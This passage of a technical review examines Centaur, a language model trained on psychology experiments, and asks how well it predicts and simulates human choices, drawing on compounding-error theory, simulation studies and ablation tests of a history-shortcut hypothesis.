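Suppose half the population always chooses left and half always chooses right. Before the first trial, the best predictor gives each option a probability of 0.5. Once the first choice is known, it gives that option a probability of 1 on every later trial. To simulate a participant, the program samples the first choice from the predictor and adds it to the prompt, so every later sample repeats that choice. About half of the simulated participants choose left every time and half choose right every time, as in the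 population.

If the program instead drew each trial from an empty history, every choice would be a separate coin flip. The overall share of left choices would still be 50 percent, but a participant who made 100 identical choices would almost never appear.

The same thing happens more gradually when people are less extreme. If half the population chooses left 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent, the best estimate of the probability of left is 0.5 at first, 0.82 after one left choice and 0.89 after two. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) points out that predicting a sequence step by step amounts to Bayesian inference about the hidden variables that govern it. Here the hidden variable is the kind of person. The early random draws determine which kind of person the run will represent, and the prompt doesn't need to describe that person.

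This works only while the record stays in the prompt. If a session outgrows the model's context and the program cuts off the early trials, the simulated participant can gradually start behaving like a different person.

### Histories that people never produce

The NLL on human data rises only slightly when a model gives some probability to things that nobody does. Suppose that on every trial a model gives 1 percent probability to an act no participant would take, such as abandoning a machine that has paid out twenty times in a row. This adds −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats per choice, to the NLL. Over 100 trials, 63 percent of simulated runs will contain at least one such act, which is not far below the limit of 71 percent set by Pinsker's inequality.

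From then on, the model is predicting from a history unlike any in its training data, and no score on human data limits how strange its next choice can be. (A model with no excess at all would never get there, because it would give such histories a probability of zero.)

Robotics researchers know this problem from imitation learning, in which a machine learns a skill from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the expert's next action, just as Centaur is trained to predict a participant's next choice. If a driving model trained this way drifts slightly towards the edge of the road, its camera shows a view that isn't in the expert's recordings, so it steers worse and drifts further.

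In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that the harm can grow with the square of the session's length. For example, a clone that makes a mistake on one trial in 1,000 when it follows the expert's history would average 0.1 mistakes in a one-step test over 100 trials. If it acts alone and never recovers after its first mistake, it will be wrong on an average of about five trials out of 100, and on nearly four times as many if the session is twice as long.

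Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this growth is not inevitable. The older analysis counts mistakes, whereas language models train on NLL. They use the same cancellation as in the KL calculation. The task's own probabilities drop out, so minimising the NLL of the choices is equivalent to fitting the distribution of whole sessions by maximum likelihood. Suppose the true behaviour is among those the model could learn, and the model uses the same parameters on every trial, as a language model does. The error in the distribution of whole sessions then shrinks as the number of recorded sessions grows, and depends little, if at all, on session length.

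Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Models that imitated a simulated walking robot and an expert player of an Atari game did not fall further behind the expert as sessions got longer. But in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, imitation got worse with longer sequences. The researchers attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert.

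This guarantee has two limitations for simulated participants. First, it depends on the number of sessions, not choices, and Psych-101 averages only about 376 sessions per experiment, despite having more than ten million choices in total. Second, it requires that the model be able to represent true human behaviour. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the model cannot, errors can compound again. In the paper's examples, some available model is close to the true distribution of sessions, but training on NLL selects another whose error grows in proportion to session length until it is about as large as it can be. No training objective that adds up step-by-step losses can rule this out. Other methods can in principle, but they require impractical amounts of computation.

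Nobody has shown that any setting of Centaur's adapters matches human choice probabilities after every history. The more cautious result is therefore the better guide, and long simulations are less trustworthy than short ones.

### What the participant knew and the transcript omits

A predictor with no excess can still produce unrealistic sessions if participants knew something about the task that the transcript omits. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The transcript records only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

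Each box holds the prize half the time, so the best prediction is that the expert will open each with 50 percent probability. Once the expert opens a box, the model can correctly predict a prize, because every opened box in the records contained one. If the model chooses instead, it opens a box at random and still predicts a prize with certainty, but half the time the box contains a frog.

Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion because the model treats its own random choice as evidence about the world. In the KL calculation, the feedback terms no longer cancel. An opened box holds the prize every time in the human transcripts but half the time in the simulation. The boxes have not changed, and the frequencies differ because the model's choices, unlike the expert's, do not depend on where the prize is.

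The effect is worse in longer tasks. Ortega and colleagues give the example of a five-armed bandit in which the best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who knows the best arm chooses it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Seeing the expert choose an arm therefore multiplies the odds that it is the best one, relative to any other arm, by 6, while seeing the arm fail to pay only divides those odds by 3. If the model updates on its own choices in the same way, the odds double for an arm that it picked at random and that paid nothing.

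The resulting player becomes more likely to repeat its first guess because it treats its own choices as evidence. In two of the paper's three sample runs, the model spent most of its twenty rounds on a wrong arm. When the calculation counted only the payoffs as evidence, all three runs settled on the best arm.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied a similar bandit over 2,000 steps. Under some settings the imitator picked an arm at random and kept choosing it to the end despite constant negative feedback, so it was right only one time in five. Small changes in how noisy the feedback was or how reliable the expert was could make a successful imitator fail. Imitation worked over a wider range of conditions when the expert made more mistakes, because a less reliable expert's choices reveal less about the right answer.

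Treating sampled choices as evidence made the simulation work for the left–right population because a person's taste for left affects only that person's choices, so a random draw can settle what that taste is. The location of a prize differs because it also affects the feedback, and a random draw cannot change where the prize is.

Many psychology experiments are safe from self-delusion because a complete transcript contains everything participants know about the task. In an ordinary bandit task, for example, participants know about the payoffs only from the instructions and the outcomes they have seen. The risk arises when the transcript is incomplete. Suppose participants learned which machine was better in a practice block that the transcript leaves out. Their first presses would reliably indicate the better machine. A model generating its own choices would press a machine at random, then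 predict later choices as if that press were evidence that the machine was better.

Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model removes this bias. Ortega and colleagues describe a form of training that removes it, in which the model makes its own choices and an expert then reveals what they would have done at each point. This requires an expert who is present and knows the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues say that learning the same thing from existing records is an open problem, and Psych-101 contains only such records.

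### Sampling at other temperatures

The chain-rule argument assumes sampling at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. Temperatures below 1 favour the most likely option, and at zero the program always picks it.

Suppose a model correctly gives a probability of 0.80 to pressing F. At a temperature of 0.5, the simulated participants press F 94 percent of the time, and at a temperature of 2 they press it 67 percent of the time. Log loss at the lower temperature is 0.11 nats per choice higher than at a temperature of 1. Fine-tuning gave Centaur an advantage of 0.14 nats over unmodified Llama on new participants, so a poorly chosen temperature can undo much of that improvement.

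Temperature also changes which people appear in a simulation. Suppose 60 percent of a population always chooses left and 40 percent always chooses right. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of simulated participants who choose right falls from 40 to 31 percent. At a temperature of zero, all simulated participants choose left.

Rare events are especially sensitive to temperature. The repetition model switches an average of once per 100-trial run at a temperature of 1, but only about once in 100 runs at 0.5.

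Low temperatures make a model's output look more stable, but they can reduce diversity and accuracy. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* found that lowering the temperature of Qwen base models and using instruction-tuned versions both reduced the entropy of the generated text but raised the NLL on human text.

A different temperature is justified if the model's probabilities are systematically too extreme or too cautious. Researchers can test this by finding the temperature that gives the lowest NLL on held-out human choices, and then simulate with that temperature. Braverman and colleagues proposed a more thorough correction, which adjusts the probabilities of whole sequences and provably improves prediction while bringing the model's entropy into line with its NLL. The exact version takes too much computation to be practical. A simpler version with one word of lookahead lowered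 the effective number of plausible next words in one model's generated text by about 20.

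## How Centaur behaves when it runs an experiment on its own

Two research groups have had Centaur complete whole experiments using its own choices, and reached opposite conclusions. In the *Nature* paper, Binz and colleagues simulated three experiments and concluded that Centaur can generate meaningful, human-like behaviour. A month later, in August 2025, Sabrina Namazova, Sebastian Musslick and colleagues simulated three experiments for *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* and concluded that Centaur was not yet a reliable stand-in for participants. Both sets of experiments included the horizon task, so the choice of experiments can't fully explain the disagreement.

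### The simulations in the *Nature* paper

The horizon task measures how people balance earning points now against finding out which machine is better. After four choices dictated by the task, the player gets either one free choice or six. Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points per simulated game, against 52.78 for people. Individual scores varied about equally, with standard deviations of 2.89 for Centaur and 2.90 for people.

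Binz and colleagues supported this comparison with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. The result was significant (P = 0.02) for a margin of three points in either direction. That margin is generous, at slightly more than one standard deviation of the human scores. If two machines give 56 and 48 points on average, random choices score 52 and perfect play scores 56, so three points covers most of the range. The margin is stricter when the machines' averages are further apart. Centaur outscored people by 1.34 points, a Cohen's d of 0.46, which is close to a medium effect.

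The team also estimated each player's information bonus, which is how much the player favours the less familiar machine beyond what its payoffs so far justify. Directed exploration means choosing a machine in order to learn about it. Centaur's information bonuses were similar to people's, whereas many other language models show no directed exploration.

The second simulation used the two-step task with spaceships and planets, which psychologists use to distinguish two ways of learning. Suppose spaceship A usually flies to the red planet, but this time it takes the player to the blue planet, where the player finds treasure. A "model-free" learner takes A again because A came before a reward. A "model-based" learner switches to spaceship B because it knows that B usually flies to the blue planet.

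Some people learn in one of these ways, some in the other, and some mix the two. Centaur's simulated players varied in the same way, and the distribution of how model-based they were has two peaks. This is encouraging because a simulator could match the human average even if every player used the same mixture. It also fits the theoretical argument that early random choices can determine what kind of person a run simulates. But the evidence is a visual comparison of two distributions, and Centaur's training data include the spaceship version of the task.

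In the third simulation, a social prediction game, participants predict what another player will do in four well-known economic games. The other player is either a person or an artificial agent whose choices have matching statistics. Centaur predicted correctly 64 percent of the time for people and 35 percent for artificial agents. Human participants in the original study showed the same pattern. If each prediction is between two moves, 35 percent is worse than chance, so Centaur must have kept predicting human-like moves that the agents did not make. This suggests that Centaur shares a human bias about how others behave, but the game provides little evidence about whether Centaur's own choices over a long session look human.

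In the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, praised Centaur as the first model to handle such a range of tasks much as a human participant would. The three simulations give that view some support, but they mostly compare overall scores and fitted parameters. They don't follow behaviour from trial to trial, where the later tests found problems.

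### When the better machine changes

Namazova and colleagues first tested the models on the 100-trial reversal task, in which the two machines swap their payout rates of 80 and 20 percent after trial 50. Centaur's training data include a similar task with several reversals, but the team used only one so that any adaptation would be easy to see. They ran each model 32 times, with a different random seed for each simulated participant.

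The reference data in this comparison came from a simulated Rescorla–Wagner learner, not from people. The learner had a learning rate of 0.5 and starting values of 0.5. It chose each machine with probability proportional to exp(βV), where V is the machine's learned value and β, set to 2.5, controls how consistently the learner picks the higher-valued machine.

This artificial learner adjusts its choices quickly. Suppose its values match the true payout rates of 0.8 and 0.2, so that it picks the better machine 82 percent of the time. After one unrewarded press, the better machine's value falls to 0.4 and the probability of choosing it falls to 62 percent. After a second, both machines have a value of 0.2 and the learner is equally likely to choose either.

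Centaur predicted this learner's choices better than Llama did. But when each model played on its own, Llama's behaviour looked more like the learner's, while Centaur's reversal was weak and varied widely between runs. The theoretical example of a model that only repeats its last choice shows the same gap between prediction and simulation.

The NLL scores measure how well the models predict a simple learning rule, not real people, who may be slower or less consistent. The paper's main text calls the Llama models base models, but its supplement identifies them as the Instruct versions, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. Such training makes models worse at predicting people, but it could also make them better at winning points, which involves switching machines after the reversal. The experiment therefore can't show that fine-tuning on human choices weakened Llama's ability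 to reverse. A fairer test would run the base version of Llama on its own.

The supplement describes individual Centaur runs that neither problem explains. In some runs, Centaur settled on the first machine after a few trials and chose it every time from then on, even though that machine paid out only one time in five during the second half. In others, it chose the first machine between 40 and 60 percent of the time throughout, as if choosing at random.

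Namazova and colleagues show only selected runs and don't count how many were of each type. Readers can't work out these counts from a group average either. Suppose that of 32 runs, 8 always choose the first machine, 8 choose at random, and 16 adapt well, moving from 80 percent on the first machine to 20 percent. The group's average would fall from 78 to 48 percent, which looks like a mild reversal in every run.

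For even one run in ten to stay on the first machine through all 50 trials after the reversal, the model's probability of repeating its choice must average about 0.955 per trial, even though that machine loses on four trials out of five. Namazova and colleagues note that people and animals usually switch within several trials. A few inattentive people might also never switch, but the study has no human data on how many would.

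### Two verdicts on the horizon task

For the horizon task, Namazova and colleagues did use human data, from the 31 participants in the first experiment of the original 2014 study. They gave each simulated player the same series of games as one of those participants. They then measured how often players chose the machine with the higher true average, separately for games with one free choice and games with six, and for each number of choices remaining.

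In these data, people choose the apparently worse machine more often when they have six free choices than when they have only one, because what they learn can still be useful later. In the longer games, they choose the better machine more often as the game goes on. Centaur did not choose the apparently worse machine more often in the longer games, and its choices did not improve over those games as people's did. But in one-step prediction, it did about as well as the domain-specific cognitive model.

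Average reward can hide both of these failures. With the machines that pay 56 and 48 points, a player who chooses the better one 75 percent of the time throughout earns an average of 54 points. A player who starts at 60 percent and rises in equal steps to 90 percent over six choices earns the same average, but only this second player moves from exploring to using what they have learned.

The information bonus is closer to the purpose of the task, but it must also be compared between short and long games. Someone might prefer the less familiar machine because they like variety, and would do so even with one choice left. The preference is exploration only if it grows when there is time to use the information. The *Nature* paper plots one bonus parameter for people and for Centaur, and does not show choices by game length or trials remaining. Centaur could therefore have a human-like information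 bonus and still lack the horizon effect, so the two teams' results don't necessarily conflict.

Namazova and colleagues' measure is the better test of what the task was designed to detect, because it uses the feature that the experimenters varied. But it captures exploration incompletely. People choose the worse machine for at least two reasons: to gather information, and because their choices become more random when they have time to recover from a mistake. The share of optimal choices combines the two, so the measure could stay the same if a model increased one and reduced the other.

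As described in the supplement, the Rescorla–Wagner model, the cognitive model compared with Centaur, has no term for the number of choices remaining, so it cannot produce a horizon effect on the first free choice either. Its similar NLL shows only that Centaur predicted choices about as well as a model that lacks the effect. The comparison is also rough because the test set contained only six people.

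A model that misses the horizon effect, which the experiment was designed to measure, can have almost the same NLL as one that captures it. Suppose people choose the better machine on their first free choice 75 percent of the time in short games and 60 percent in long ones. A model that predicts 67.5 percent in both cases loses about 0.013 nats on each first choice. If its later predictions are perfect and there are equal numbers of short and long games, the loss averages less than 0.004 nats across all free choices. On a leaderboard, that difference would be too small to notice next to Centaur's 0.14-nat lead over Llama.

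### Card sorting and a newer test

The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a common test of mental flexibility that is not in Centaur's training data. Participants match each card to one of four key cards by colour, form or number, without being told which rule applies. The rule changes from time to time without warning. In Namazova and colleagues' version, the feedback is "REPEAT" after a correct match and "SWITCH" after a wrong one.

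The human data came from 375 undergraduates. The comparison model tracks how much attention a participant gives to each of the three rules. After "REPEAT", it moves attention towards the rule just used, and after "SWITCH" it moves attention towards the other two. The team fitted one set of parameters to 80 percent of the participants, which gave rates of 0.967 after "REPEAT" and 0.656 after "SWITCH". At these rates, nearly all attention is on the rule just used after a single "REPEAT", while a "SWITCH" removes about two-thirds of that rule's attention.

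The team then tested the models on the remaining participants and also had the models play through the same series of cards on their own. Centaur made substantially more perseveration errors (keeping a rule after being told to switch) and set-loss errors (abandoning a rule after being told to repeat it) than people did, and its overall accuracy was lower. The attention model, with four parameters, came closer to human behaviour and also had a better NLL than Centaur. One-step prediction would therefore have revealed Centaur's problem on this task, which it failed to do on the other two.

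Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) also found card sorting to be Centaur's weak point, although Centaur did better overall in their study, *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*. They looked for ways to tell people from bots by how they do a task, even when both score equally well. Milena Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, two of the four authors, had also worked on Centaur. The study compared Centaur with 97 people and three AI assistants from 2025 on card sorting and two other tasks. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw from four decks with different risks and rewards. In the Information Sampling Task, they pay to reveal numbers before judging which of two rows has the higher average.

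For each task, the researchers calculated statistics such as how often a player repeats a winning choice, or how much accuracy drops when the card-sorting rule changes. The table shows how far each model is from people on these statistics, measured as an average absolute Cohen's d (lower is more human-like). The last two rows are averages over five models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that the researchers fine-tuned themselves.

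| Model | Information sampling | Iowa gambling | Card sorting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.56 | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 3.32 | 0.48 | 1.65 |
| Fine-tuned on single choices | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuned on whole runs as well | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Centaur was the most human-like of the four existing models on average, but Claude was closer to people on card sorting. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell human sessions from machine ones. It labeled 44 percent of Centaur's sessions as human, compared with at most 8 percent for each of the three assistants. But its training data included none of Centaur's sessions, and a classifier trained on them would probably catch more because it could learn Centaur's particular mistakes. The tasks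 were also short, with at most ten trials each, so errors had less room to build up than in a 100-trial reversal task.

The fine-tuned models help show the source of the difficulty. One set learned only to predict each human choice, as Centaur did, but from data on the task in question. Rmus and colleagues point out that this kind of training can let small deviations on each trial accumulate over a session. For the other set, they had the model also play through a simulated session at each training step, using its own choices, and added a penalty that grew with the gap between that session's statistics and the human averages.

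The added penalty made little difference on information sampling, but on card sorting it reduced the average distance from 0.66 to 0.21. Predicting single choices worked least well on card sorting, where players must notice when the rule changes, and training on the model's own sessions corrected much of the error. This agrees with Namazova and colleagues' finding that Centaur adapts poorly when payoffs or rules change.

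However, the improvement was narrow. The classifier accepted 66 percent of sessions from models trained with the penalty, but only 39 percent when the researchers scored them on statistics left out of the training. When a model trained on one task played another, the classifier accepted 20 percent, less than half of Centaur's rate. Researchers can train a model to reproduce statistics they already know matter, but a simulator for new experiments has to reproduce the relevant statistics without having been trained on them.

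Centaur's developers have come closest to a published reply in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. Its team includes Eric Schulz, Akshay Jagadish and Griffiths from the Centaur project, and Younes Strittmatter, one of Namazova's co-authors. They accept that Centaur diverges from people in places. They simulated a task in which participants choose between products without feedback, and each trial is a separate problem. They argue that this is one reason the simulations were useful, since researchers had found that Centaur departs from human behaviour when trials depend on one another. They also recommend switching to human participants when an experiment moves too far from Centaur's training data.

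*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more favourable, stating that models like Centaur can generate new data that are often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour, provided that researchers keep checking them against held-out human data. The 44 percent acceptance rate gives this claim some support for short tasks, but the evidence so far is against it for longer tasks in which a player must respond to changing feedback.

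### Conditions that no participant has faced

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur with tasks and instructions far outside the human range. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (Cathleen O'Grady, *Science*, 2025) describes two of these tests. In a short-term memory test, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven. In a reaction-time test, the researchers could prompt it to respond in one millisecond, far faster than any person can.

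The memory result is easy to explain, because the digits stay in the prompt and a language model can copy them. To reproduce 256 digits without a mistake even half the time, it needs to give each correct digit an average probability of about 0.997, which is not unusual for copying. Psych-101 includes digit-span experiments, so Centaur was trained on examples of people forgetting digits, but only from lists of the lengths that experimenters gave to people.

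Testing on held-out human data can't detect this kind of failure. Suppose two models make identical predictions for lists of up to 15 digits, but on longer lists one predicts that recall keeps getting worse and the other starts copying the digits perfectly. If no participant saw a longer list, both models have the same NLL. Any psychologist would know that recall should keep getting worse, and a cognitive model with a fixed memory capacity would predict this too, because the limit is part of its equations. Centaur has no built-in limit and has to infer one from examples.

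In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues argue that this is a general problem. They say that Centaur lacks the most basic constraints on human cognition, so it behaves implausibly when given simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further, arguing that the same method could probably model any data with statistical regularities, including behaviour no human could produce. If so, any human limitations Centaur has must come from its data, and they can't be relied on in situations the data don't cover.

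The reaction-time test is weaker evidence. Centaur produces text, so a response time in its output is only a number that it has predicted, with no connection to how long a person or the model itself would take. A prompt that asks for an impossible number may simply get one. Binz and colleagues estimated response times differently, from how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities over the available responses. People tend to be slower when a choice is more uncertain. Across nearly four million recorded response times, statistical models based on Centaur's uncertainty explained 87 percent of the variance, compared with 75 percent for Llama's and 77 percent for the cognitive models'. (These figures can include stable differences between participants, so uncertainty alone probably explains less.)

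The *Nature* paper describes Centaur as able to predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in natural language. Both of Bowers's tests can be expressed that way, so they are good evidence against that broad claim. But a model can be useful without handling every absurd request, and nobody is likely to run an experiment that asks people to remember 256 digits. The tests show much less about how Centaur behaves in an ordinary memory test, for which its failures on reversal learning and card sorting are a more relevant warning.

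Extreme conditions could still matter in practice if researchers use Centaur to design experiments. A program searching for the design with the largest effect will often try longer lists, bigger rewards or shorter time limits, and may eventually reach conditions that no participant has faced. Oh and Gobet make a similar distinction for their smaller models. They consider the models' estimates of the noise ceiling trustworthy for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101, but unvalidated for other kinds. Researchers running such a search would need to set limits in advance, for example by allowing only list lengths found in the human data.

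## What information the predictions depend on

In some runs of the reversal task, Centaur settled on one machine early and never switched, however badly it paid. A model would behave this way if it predicted each choice mainly from earlier choices and made little use of the payoffs. Since 2025, several critics have argued that Centaur relies on such a shortcut. They test this by deleting or altering parts of a transcript and measuring how much worse the predictions become.

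### The shortcut hypothesis

Oh and Gobet divide a transcript into four kinds of information: the instructions (I), the stimuli, meaning what the participant sees on each trial including the coming one (S), the feedback (F) and the past choices (C). A model like Centaur estimates P(next choice | I, S, F, C). In its strict form, the shortcut hypothesis holds that the past choices already carry everything the model uses:

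P(next choice | I, S, F, C) = P(next choice | C)

Oh and Gobet call this history sufficiency. They also test a looser version, format sufficiency, in which the model uses the recurring layout of the sentences to locate the choices but does not use the meaning of the sentences.

A model could predict real people well from their past choices alone. Suppose participants play two machines, one that always pays and one that never does. The paying machine is F for half of them and J for the other half. After a few trials, nearly everyone has found the paying machine and stays with it. A model given only "F, F, F, F" can confidently predict another F, because in human records a run of Fs almost always means that F pays. The model doesn't need the payoffs because the participant's choices already reflect them.

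When the same model runs on its own, the earlier choices in its prompt are its own, not those of a person responding to the payoffs. It chooses the first machine at random and then repeats that choice, so half of the simulated participants spend the session on a machine that never pays. The payoffs are in the prompt but the model doesn't use them, whereas in Ortega and colleagues' example of the prize and the frog, the transcript left out something the expert knew.

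Using past choices is reasonable in itself, since they are good evidence about a person and people tend to repeat themselves. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) notes that a repeated choice can reflect what someone has learned about rewards, a tendency to repeat regardless of the outcome, or both. Both explanations predict the same next press while the chosen machine keeps giving rewards, but their predictions differ when the payoffs change.

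### Predictions with the task removed

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested Centaur on four experiments. In two of them, they removed the task information and kept the participants' choices. One was a bandit task with 30 options, in which neighbouring options have similar payoffs. Xie and Zhu deleted every payoff and kept only the list of options, a marker for each new block and the participant's choices. The other was a judgement task in which people use several cues to pick a number on a nine-point scale, so deleting the cues left only a string of numbers.

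Centaur still outperformed the domain-specific cognitive models when the prompt omitted the task. In other experiments, Xie and Zhu kept the task but removed the choice history, and Centaur underperformed. They conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from sequential dependencies in people's choices.

Beating the cognitive model is not a demanding test, though. Oh and Gobet repeated the first kind of test on Centaur. On the 30-option bandit, its NLL was 1.82 with the full prompt and 2.62 with the choices alone, against 2.76 for the cognitive model and 3.40 for guessing. Removing the rest of the prompt halved Centaur's lead over guessing, but it still beat the cognitive model. On the judgement task, Centaur lost three-quarters of its lead over guessing and did about as well as the cognitive model.

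The result with the history removed can also be interpreted less critically. In one of those experiments, participants chose between two products rated by experts. Without earlier trials, the prompt has no information about how this participant weighs the experts, so one would expect worse predictions. Centaur also predicted poorly when given only the choices, scoring 0.74, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.06 with the full prompt. To predict well in this experiment, a model has to see both the ratings and the choices that went with them.

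Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur best captures human behaviour. They did this in three ways. In the instruction-free condition, they deleted the instructions and kept the trials. In the context-free condition, they deleted everything except the choices. In the misleading-instruction condition, they kept the trials but replaced the instructions with an order that Centaur "must always output the character J" whenever a choice was due, whatever the surrounding text said.

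When only the choices were left, Centaur did significantly better than the cognitive models on two of the four tasks. In the other two conditions, it beat the cognitive models on all four tasks and unmodified Llama on two. If Centaur had followed the instruction to output J, its predictions would have been far from what people chose. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a participant tends to repeat or alternate choices.

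But the intact prompt gave significantly better predictions than any of the altered ones on every task, so Centaur was using some of the information Liu and Ding removed. The cognitive models are again a weak standard. On the gardening task, one of the four, the cognitive model does worse than guessing. In Oh and Gobet's tests, Centaur does no better than guessing on that task when its prompt contains only the choices, yet it still beats the cognitive model.

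Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes the third condition differently from the paper. It gives the instruction as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. In the paper, the letter in the instruction is J, and the scores measure how well Centaur predicted people's choices, whether or not those choices were correct. The article also quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks that four tasks do not refute the broader research programme but that Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof.

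### Whether Centaur should have pressed J

Centaur is meant to predict people's choices, so ignoring the instruction to output J is not clearly a fault. Its training data came from volunteers who mostly did what the experimenter asked, and probably included no participant who disregarded the instructions from beginning to end. Liu and Ding's transcripts appear to show such a participant, because the people in them never saw the instruction to output J and pressed whichever key suited the real task.

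If a participant told to press J presses other keys, a good forecaster should quickly stop expecting obedience. Suppose it is initially 95 percent sure that the participant is obedient, and that obedient participants press J 99 percent of the time while the rest press it half the time. After one press of another key, the probability that this participant is obedient falls to about 28 percent. After a second, it is below 1 percent. A model that kept predicting J for the whole session would be following the instruction itself instead of predicting the participant's behavior.

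The first choice in a session is more revealing than later ones, because nothing has contradicted the instruction yet. Another good test would be to let Centaur do the task itself with the instruction to press J and count how often it does so. Liu and Ding instead scored Centaur's predictions on human sessions, where most trials come after the participant has visibly departed from the instruction.

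The same neglect of instructions would be a serious fault in a simulation, because at the start of a run the prompt contains little besides the instructions. A person told to press J would press J. If Centaur gives the other key a substantial probability, it will eventually sample that key, and every later prediction is then conditioned on the record of someone who ignores instructions. This barely affects one-step scores, because they average the first prediction with all the later ones.

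Many experiments also vary the instructions on purpose, for example by telling one group to hurry and another to be careful. A simulator that made little use of instructions would find little difference between the groups, and a researcher might take that for a prediction about people. (The reaction-time test by Bowers and colleagues exposed the opposite problem, an instruction that Centaur followed and no human could.)

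### Removing the prompt piece by piece

Oh and Gobet's own tests are much broader, using altered transcripts from 32 of the experiments in Psych-101. In 27 of these, the number of options is fixed, so the expected score from guessing is known. They had to exclude most memory experiments because hiding the word that a participant is supposed to remember makes the task impossible.

Researchers removed information from the transcripts in three steps. For example, a transcript of a bandit task might contain the line "You press F and get 4 points." The first step deleted the instructions and left this line unchanged. The second step masked the content, so the line became "You press F and get some points," and a list of the response keys replaced the instructions. The third step kept only that list and "You press F." The masked version tests whether the transcript's format is enough to predict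 choices, because it keeps the layout of every trial but hides what the participant saw and earned.

To compare experiments, Oh and Gobet calculate how much of the model's lead over guessing survives. With k options,

R = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − NLL with full prompt)

R is the share of a model's improvement over random guessing that remains when part of the prompt is removed. It is 1 if the removal doesn't worsen the predictions and 0 if it leaves them no better than guessing. In a bandit task with four machines whose payoffs drift over time, guessing gives an average negative log-likelihood of ln 4, or 1.39, per choice (lower is better). Centaur's is 0.71 with the full prompt and 0.86 with only the choices, so R = (1.39 − 0.86)/(1.39 − 0.71) = 0.53/0.68 = 0.78.

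Oh and Gobet tested eight main models, of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 27 experiments. On average, the models retained 0.84 without the instructions, −0.12 with the stimuli and feedback masked, and −0.26 with only the choices. Masking the stimuli and feedback accounted for 75.7 percent of the total loss, and deleting the instructions for 12.5 percent. Oh and Gobet reject both versions of the shortcut hypothesis.

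The same removals were also run on Centaur, which tests directly whether the result from small models holds for a large one. Averaging Centaur's published scores gives about 0.89, −0.2 and −0.25, close to the averages for the smaller models. The table gives Centaur's NLL in seven of the experiments (lower is better).

| Experiment | Full prompt | No instructions | Content masked | Choices only | Guessing | Cognitive model |
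|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products rated by experts | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Gardening | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Nine-point judgement | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.20 | 1.92 |
| Subway navigation | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.30 | 1.61 | None |
| 30-option bandit | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.62 | 3.40 | 2.76 |
| Drifting four-armed bandit | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.39 | 0.90 |
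| Two-step task | 0.48 | 0.53 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The strict hypothesis that Centaur ignores stimuli and feedback is wrong as a general account, because hiding them makes its predictions much worse in most experiments.

However, the negative averages understate how much information the past choices contain. In this two-step task, the participant sees one of two pairs of spaceships on each trial. Masking hides which pair is on offer, so the model has to spread its predictions over four keys. Guessing among four keys scores 1.39, but the formula's baseline is guessing between two, which scores 0.69. A model that extracted nothing from the masked prompt would therefore get an R of about −3.3. Centaur gets about −2.6 from the choices alone, which is better than guessing among four keys but appears far below chance because the baseline assumes two.

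Five experiments pull Centaur's averages below zero: three versions of the two-step task, a bandit with changing payoffs, and a learning task in which its score of 2.01 matches guessing among seven or eight keys. Without those five, Centaur keeps an average of about 0.47 of its lead over guessing with the content masked and 0.39 with only the choices. With only the choices, it keeps more than half of that lead in roughly a third of the 27 experiments and performs at chance or worse in another third.

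Xie and Zhu's finding therefore holds beyond the experiments they tested, but not in every experiment. In eight of the 27 experiments, Centaur predicts people's choices better from their past choices alone than the cognitive model does when given the whole task. The cognitive models' shared parameters may partly explain this.

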